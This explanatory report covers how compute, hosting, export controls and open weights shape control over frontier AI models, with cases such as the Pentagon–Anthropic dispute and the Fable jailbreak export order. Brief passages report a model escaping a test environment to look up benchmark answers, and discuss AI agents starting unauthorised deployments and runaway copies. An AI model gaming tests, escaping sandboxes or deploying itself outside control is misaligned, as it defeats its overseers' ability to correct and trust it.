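A binding rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they may not buy took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, said it wanted to prevent "remote computing arrangements" in third countries from getting round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre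 that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the earlier example work with 16-bit numbers, each scores 16,000, and 750 of them reach the limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. For the customers it covers, the export rule is therefore far stricter than the thresholds for frontier training.

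The rule also covers chips that change use after delivery, and it adds together data centres that share work as a single system. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. In practice, a host must now find out who owns its larger customers and track how much compute each one gets. These are the first steps of a know-your-customer scheme, but the test is where a company has its headquarters, not how a model behaves or how an American developer acts.

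### Checks built into the chips

A chip supplier normally knows less than a host, because a chip doesn't need its maker to work after it leaves the factory. Location verification is meant to tell the supplier or a government at least where the chip is. The chip exchanges messages with a server in a known place, and software measures the delay. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Slow equipment along the route can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

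Nvidia has such a system, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines delays with other data from the servers and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the method can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but can't distinguish neighbouring data centres.

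Congress may make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that go abroad, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Inspections of data centres and declarations by companies, as well as signals from the chips, could satisfy the bill as drafted. Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's own staff privately told one of the bill's sponsors that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is not yet law, but by 9 December it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after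 Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) expected Congress to pass within days.

Location checks would mainly help against smuggling. A chip in the right building can still serve a customer on another continent, and knowing where it is tells an inspector nothing about the model it runs. Finding a missing chip also doesn't switch it off. Nvidia wrote in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches and should not have any. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a company that has broken the rules, but this would hurt the company's plans for the next year much more than its current work.

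### When the developer is its own host

Heim and colleagues say that developers with their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, should not be able to avoid the rules by calling their compute internal. Egan and Heim were more tentative in 2023. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their own compute use, but left the details to further research.

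Extending the rules to these companies does not restore an independent check. Google has good reason to protect Gemini's weights from thieves, so security, the first of the host's four jobs, would hardly suffer. It can also keep records as good as any host's. But if Google misreported the size of a training run, no other company would have billing records showing the correct figure, and if it broke a rule, Google would have to cut off its own computing power. SpaceX hosts both Anthropic's models and its own model, Grok, at its Colossus II data centre. It can count the hours that Anthropic's models run there, but nobody outside SpaceX counts the hours for Grok.

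Outsiders would still have some evidence. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to Meta, Broadcom knows how many it has supplied to Google, and power companies know how much electricity a data centre draws. The 2023 executive order would have made more use of such physical evidence. It required owners of very large clusters, those with fast connections between machines and a peak above 10^20 operations per second, to report the clusters' locations, whether or not they rented them out. Government inspectors could go further by comparing a company's declared training runs with its chips and power use. They could estimate total computation as a host does, but in less detail, and would have to rely on the company or on confidential computing for the rest. If they found a violation, there would be no host that could cut off the developer, so a government would have to order the developer to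 shut down its own machines.

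## When have hosts and governments cut off access, and why?

The best-known case of a cloud host dropping a customer is Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its hosting the following night. Amazon said that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler could not moderate its users effectively. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores the same weekend.

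Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, but a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore the service. It took Parler about five weeks to get back online with a smaller host, SkySilk. Parler's chief executive said its other suppliers had dropped it on the same day as Amazon, which may explain why it took so long to find a host even though it needed only ordinary servers. Apple readmitted the app in May, after Parler tightened its moderation.

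Microsoft acted more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence of misuse. The company opened a second review, which it said relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, saying it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere. The rest of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military continued.

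### Chips for China

Export controls on chips affect all of a country's developers at once. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It said China was using such technology to modernise its military and commit human rights abuses. The controls were meant to hold back a rival state, so a Chinese developer could not regain access by making its models safer.

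The first rule covered chips that combined high speed with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on two of its chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The department took a year to extend the rule to both, and by then Chinese companies had bought many of them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad closed another gap, four years after the controls began.

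The US government has also offered to loosen its chip export controls in return for a share of the revenue. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent.

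DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money, which suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers. But they also gave China a reason to spend more on making its own chips, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's. Both responses fit Emerson's theory of how a weaker party reduces its dependence on a stronger one.

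### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to permit two uses of Claude, and the government withdrew its business and tried to make other companies do the same.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

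In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

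On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

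Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's access to compute, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the US military and would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The formal designation in early March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying certain military systems, directly or through contractors. On 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures, noting that the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

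Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael later added that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission, in real time, whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic suggested that the exchange with the contractor was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

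The Pentagon also objected in principle to a supplier having a veto over military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a company they rely on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic agreed that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon, but said current AI could not safely handle some uses.

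Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. Lin saw no evidence of such a risk, since Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael had also emailed Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

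On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The 2018 law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. The same could be true of any frontier developer. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" as requiring deception and Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

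The two rulings can be reconciled because they interpret different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The judges disagreed more seriously about motive. Lin thought the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals majority thought it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

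On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those that contractors supply. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors, but the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

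The Pentagon has not obtained its clause from Anthropic, and neither side needed the other enough to give way. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That would have been a serious loss, but the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply it within hours of the break.

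### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

In June the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic and got a result the same day. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards to block the hacking abilities of the underlying model, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

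The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw it. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unexplained national security threat.

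The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Amazon's role is surprising, given how much it has invested in Anthropic. But it did not close Anthropic's account, and a host loses far less by reporting a problem to the government than by cutting off a customer. Jassy also told Bessent that other developers' models worried him, so he may not have expected the government to single out Anthropic.

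Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was trivial. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. An administration official answered that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic's evidence is detailed, but the company was defending its own product.

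Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. In May it had given them a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier version of Mythos. It later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Some critics blamed the company's publicity. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were not designed for models that people use over the internet.

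On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to let the government test its most advanced models before release, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide compute for government testing and research.

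The order also affected companies it was not addressed to. OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). One person who spoke to Axios called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

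### Votes against data centres

Local voters can withhold land and planning permission. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict data centres on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026, as relayed by Political Wire in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

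These votes can delay future capacity, but they do not cut off any model already running. A developer that loses one site can look for another, since the United States has more than 3,000 counties. Voters would have more power if whole states adopted similar limits, as Emerson's account of coalitions implies. Even then, a developer could satisfy these voters by paying for its own power and using less water, without changing its models.

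### Did anyone act because a model was dangerous?

The order against Fable and Mythos comes closest to a government cutting off a model because of how the model itself behaved. The government acted because it thought a safeguard had failed, and it lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened the safeguard. But officials were worried about people using the model for cyberattacks, and they did not accuse Fable of pursuing its own goals or escaping Anthropic's control.

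The Pentagon had almost the opposite worry, that Anthropic had too much control over Claude. Michael's memorandum did mention that the model might "drift" and become less reliable, but Lin found that an installed model does not change by itself. Anthropic refused on safety grounds to let the military use Claude in lethal autonomous weapons, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from its customers and partners.

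There seems to be no public case of a host or government cutting off a frontier model because it had escaped its developer's control. This doesn't show that they would fail to act, because they may never have faced a clear case, and a developer can withdraw a worrying model before anyone else needs to. A host might also mistake a runaway copy's use of a small account for ordinary fraud and close the account without announcing it.

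The cases suggest how a host or government might learn of a problem. Amazon knew about Parler from public posts, Microsoft learned about Unit 8200 from journalists, and the White House heard about Fable from a company that had tested it. None of them found out by monitoring how much compute a customer used. The cases also show that the US government can get a leading model taken offline within a day if the developer obeys.

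In the table, speed is the time between the trigger and the loss of access.

| Who acted against whom | Trigger | Speed | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon against Parler, 2021 | Violent posts and the Capitol attack | Four days after the attack | Stop incitement on its servers | Parler went offline for five weeks, then found a new host |
| US government against Chinese chip buyers, since 2022 | China's military use of advanced computing | Immediate for some chips, a year or more for others | Hold back a rival state | Slower progress, workarounds and more Chinese chipmaking |
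| Microsoft against Unit 8200, 2025 | Press investigation | Seven weeks | Stop mass surveillance of civilians | The unit lost some services but had already moved its data |
| Pentagon against Anthropic, 2026 | Refusal to allow all lawful uses | One day to the ban, with up to six months to phase Claude out | Unrestricted military use | Anthropic kept its limits; one designation stands and a court set aside the other |
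| Commerce Department against Anthropic, 2026 | Report of a jailbreak | About a day | Keep hacking abilities from hostile users | Fable went offline for 19 days; Anthropic added a filter and promised early access |
| Local voters against data centres, 2026 | Plans for new buildings | Affects future capacity only | Protect bills, water and air | Voters backed limits in nearly every ballot |

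## Does control of hosting survive when a model can be downloaded?

The order that took Fable offline in June worked because Anthropic controlled access to every authorised copy of the model. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so no single host or developer can switch off every copy.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 in its own apps and its paid service for programmers, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). For the next twelve days, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model, as Anthropic withdrew Fable. It gave up that control on 4 November, when it published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files take up roughly 1,400 gigabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive and takes about three hours to download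 over a one-gigabit connection. Copies already downloaded would keep working even if Hugging Face deleted the page.

A developer that publishes weights also loses its other safeguards. While it runs the model itself, it can monitor for misuse, filter requests, ban users and fix weaknesses as people find them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these measures require control over access, so they don't work on copies on other people's machines. The developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

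In August, a few weeks after Moonshot published the weights of the earlier Kimi K3, the model drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train a better successor, but it could not withdraw the weights it had already published.

The last chance to act is therefore before publication. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, and a version trained on the full data solved 90.5 per cent. Their predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, so the published model was still far better at hacking.

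Open weights let users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it without fearing that the developer will change or retire it. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. A downloaded model removes that risk because it runs outside the developer's control, which also removes an overseer's power to stop it.

### How far behind the open models are

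The best open-weight models are months behind the frontier. If they were years behind, control over hosting would still cover every model that mattered. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score and the day the open-weight model became available for download. The scores came from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale.

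K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best model in existence.

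The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined several cybersecurity tests into one score (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had a score of 160, and the best closed models had 171. GLM-5.3's score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April), which put it six to seven months behind. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and Epoch made the comparison before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

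The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is.

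K3.1 Pro has since done well on tests that were new to it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that both models got about equally far in attacking three new simulated computer networks, though neither completed the hardest. The US government's order in June covered Mythos 5 and one other model. About five months later, anyone could download a model with similar abilities, and the government could not withdraw it by sending a letter to one company.

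Control over hosting therefore delays the spread of a given ability by some months. AISI points out that defenders can use that time to repair their systems, but they can do so only if they have access to the closed models or know what abilities to expect. Models behind the frontier can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

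### From one server to a data centre

To run a downloaded model, a computer must hold its weights in fast memory. The individual numbers in the weights are called parameters, and the memory they need is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and then round each one to 4 bits, usually with little loss of quality. A trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 500 gigabytes. An AI server usually has eight chips and can hold even the largest open-weight models.

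| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | An eight-chip Nvidia server that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round example | 1 trillion | 500 GB | H100, with 640 GB |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | H100, with 640 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | B300, with about 2,300 GB |

The parameter count for K3.1 Pro comes from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists a 4-bit format for Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro. The server also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the B300 machine would have about 900 gigabytes left for that.

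K3.1 Pro needs less computation than its size suggests. It is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a few of its many parts for each token. About 104 billion parameters, under 4 per cent of the total, are active at a time. The rest must stay in memory because the model may need them for the next token.

A server of this kind costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws roughly 14 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen American homes. A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could buy one. Huawei has also adapted its software to run K3.1 Pro on its own chips, so a host does not need Nvidia chips. Eight chips are far too few to trigger identity checks aimed at frontier training, or the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies.

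Serving the public takes far more hardware and so needs a data centre, which has an address and an owner. Suppose one server processes 15,000 tokens a second, counting questions and answers together. It could then handle about 1.3 billion tokens a day, or 216,000 questions of the size priced earlier (5,000 tokens in and 1,000 out). If ten million people each asked 20 such questions a day, the service would need about 930 servers, with 7,400 chips and 13 megawatts of power, before allowing for busy hours.

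Training a successor takes even more computing power. The training run in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for 90 days, which would take eight of those chips about 3,100 years. Someone who starts from downloaded weights can skip most of this work, just as Moonshot AI skipped a new pretraining run when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. But its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits the improvement to "substantially larger post-training compute", which a single server could not have supplied.

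Whoever controls large data centres therefore keeps some leverage over open-weight models. A government could order every large host in its territory to stop offering K3.1 Pro, and most people would lose access, since few own a suitable server. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban would not bind hosts abroad, and it would be least effective against people who had a server and a reason to hide.

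Chip suppliers and hosts have more influence over the next open-weight model than over the current one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, where Moonshot and Z.ai are based. A chip shortage, including one caused by export controls, could delay their next models, but it would not remove the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

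Open weights also change the problem of a runaway AI. In the earlier example of a Fable copy on a foreign host, the copy first got out of Anthropic's control. An open-weight model is outside its developer's control from the day it is published, so a copy that pursues goals nobody intended could start on any user's machine. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the research organisation METR concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started a small unauthorised deployment, but could not have kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A company looking for such a deployment has authority over the machines on which its agents work. Moonshot has no such authority over the machines that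 run downloaded copies of Kimi, and each host can search only its own machines.

### Copying abilities without copying weights

Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are kept secret. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can pick up ways of reasoning or writing code that would have taken much longer to develop from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

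In a joint advisory on 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies did this in breach of the developers' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they call these distillation campaigns the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that the campaigns greatly shortened development and reduced its cost.

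China had already rejected similar charges. Its embassy in Washington called a White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American campaign was a sign that future export controls and sanctions would target models and algorithms more directly. That may be right about Washington's intentions, but it does not establish whether the companies did what the agencies allege.

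Distillation's contribution to the Chinese models is less certain than the advisory suggests. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which published its own figures, measured how important the technique is to China's AI industry as a whole. If a company collected 10 billion tokens of answers, it would have less than a thousandth of the text that Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5, which is more than 10 trillion tokens. That is too little to replace pretraining, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, where a smaller number of good examples can change a model's behaviour. Those answers would cost $400,000 at Fable 5.2's list price, far less than a frontier training run.

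Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The wider gap on private benchmarks gives some support to his suggestion that the models only seem to match. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro are evidence against it, at least in hacking, because the model did well on networks it had not seen before.

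An American developer can close the accounts of customers it catches copying its model, which stops further copying but does not erase what another model has already learned. Catching them is also difficult. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over several providers, so each provider saw only some of them. Once a company publishes the weights of a model trained this way, people can run it on machines whose owners have no contract with the original model's developer.

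## Do frontier models still need data made by people?

A developer that distils a rival's model gets its training examples from that model, which learned mostly from human writing. Developers can also make training material with their own models, so how much they still need from people varies across four important kinds of material.

The largest source of human-made data by far is text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, books and computer code. Pretraining on this text gives a model its command of language and most of its general knowledge.

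People also produce demonstrations and ratings specifically for training. A doctor might write an ideal answer to a medical question, or choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers use this material in post-training to teach a model what a good answer looks like.

Experts write tasks for models to practise on, and schemes for grading the results. A task might be to build a table of sales by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model tries it many times, a grader scores each attempt, and software adjusts the model's weights to make successful approaches more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning. The grader may be a simple program that compares the table with the correct one, or another AI model that follows an expert's marking scheme.

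Records of users' interactions show what people ask for and whether they accept the result. SemiAnalysis says these records helped Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of programming tools, post-train competitive models without the resources of a large laboratory.

### What developers pay experts

Nobody publishes a complete total for spending on custom training data, but *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI companies were spending more than $10 billion a year on it by late 2025. About five companies accounted for nearly all of that spending.

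One of the main sellers is Mercor, an American company that hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to train and test AI models. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) summarised. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from model developers. Mercor paid its contractors roughly two-thirds of the revenue, or about $410 million. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reported that by November investors valued the company at $20 billion and its network had more than 5 million experts. Its competitor Handshake was earning from AI training at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

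For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or buy training tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex programming task occasionally costs $20,000. Developers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of a task. One supplier estimated that a developer also spends about $2,400 on compute for each task, so a badly made task can waste more than its purchase price.

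Expertise still costs much less than chips. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on practice environments, while OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Records of how people use a model have no comparable price, because developers collect them while serving customers.

### The supply of text

In 2022 Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) replaced that date with a later and much less precise one.

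Their estimate starts from the web pages that search engines index, which held about 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10 to 40 per cent of this text, after the removal of duplicates, was good enough for training. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, so they counted each usable token several times. If a fifth of the text is usable and each token counts three times, for example, the effective stock is

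510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens.

Their own central estimate of the stock was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, and very probably between 2026 and 2032. The 2022 forecast had been too early because it underestimated the potential quality of carefully filtered web pages and how well models could learn from repeated text.

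If growth had continued at that rate, the largest training sets would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. The published figures are much lower. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 8.2 trillion tokens for SK Telecom's model, and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion for another Korean model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for an American model, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives 19.7 trillion for a Korean one. None of these is a frontier model. Leading developers disclose much less, and Anthropic's figure of 10 trillion for Opus 5 is only a minimum.

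The disappointing pretraining runs of early 2025 suggest that developers ran short of good text well before they had used all the text available. The research organisation Forethought judged in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that limits on data quantity and quality were somewhat reducing the gains from larger runs.

Developers can get more use from the text they have by training on it repeatedly. Research reviewed in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as useful as new text, but the benefit then fades quickly. Paying people to write more would be far too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

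Synthetic text is much cheaper, and developers often make it by rephrasing. A model rewrites an ordinary web page as, say, a textbook passage. For Trinity Large, the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Solar Open's developer generated 4.5 trillion tokens, partly because good Korean text is scarce. Synthetic text made up as much as 64 per cent of the training data in the later stages of pretraining.

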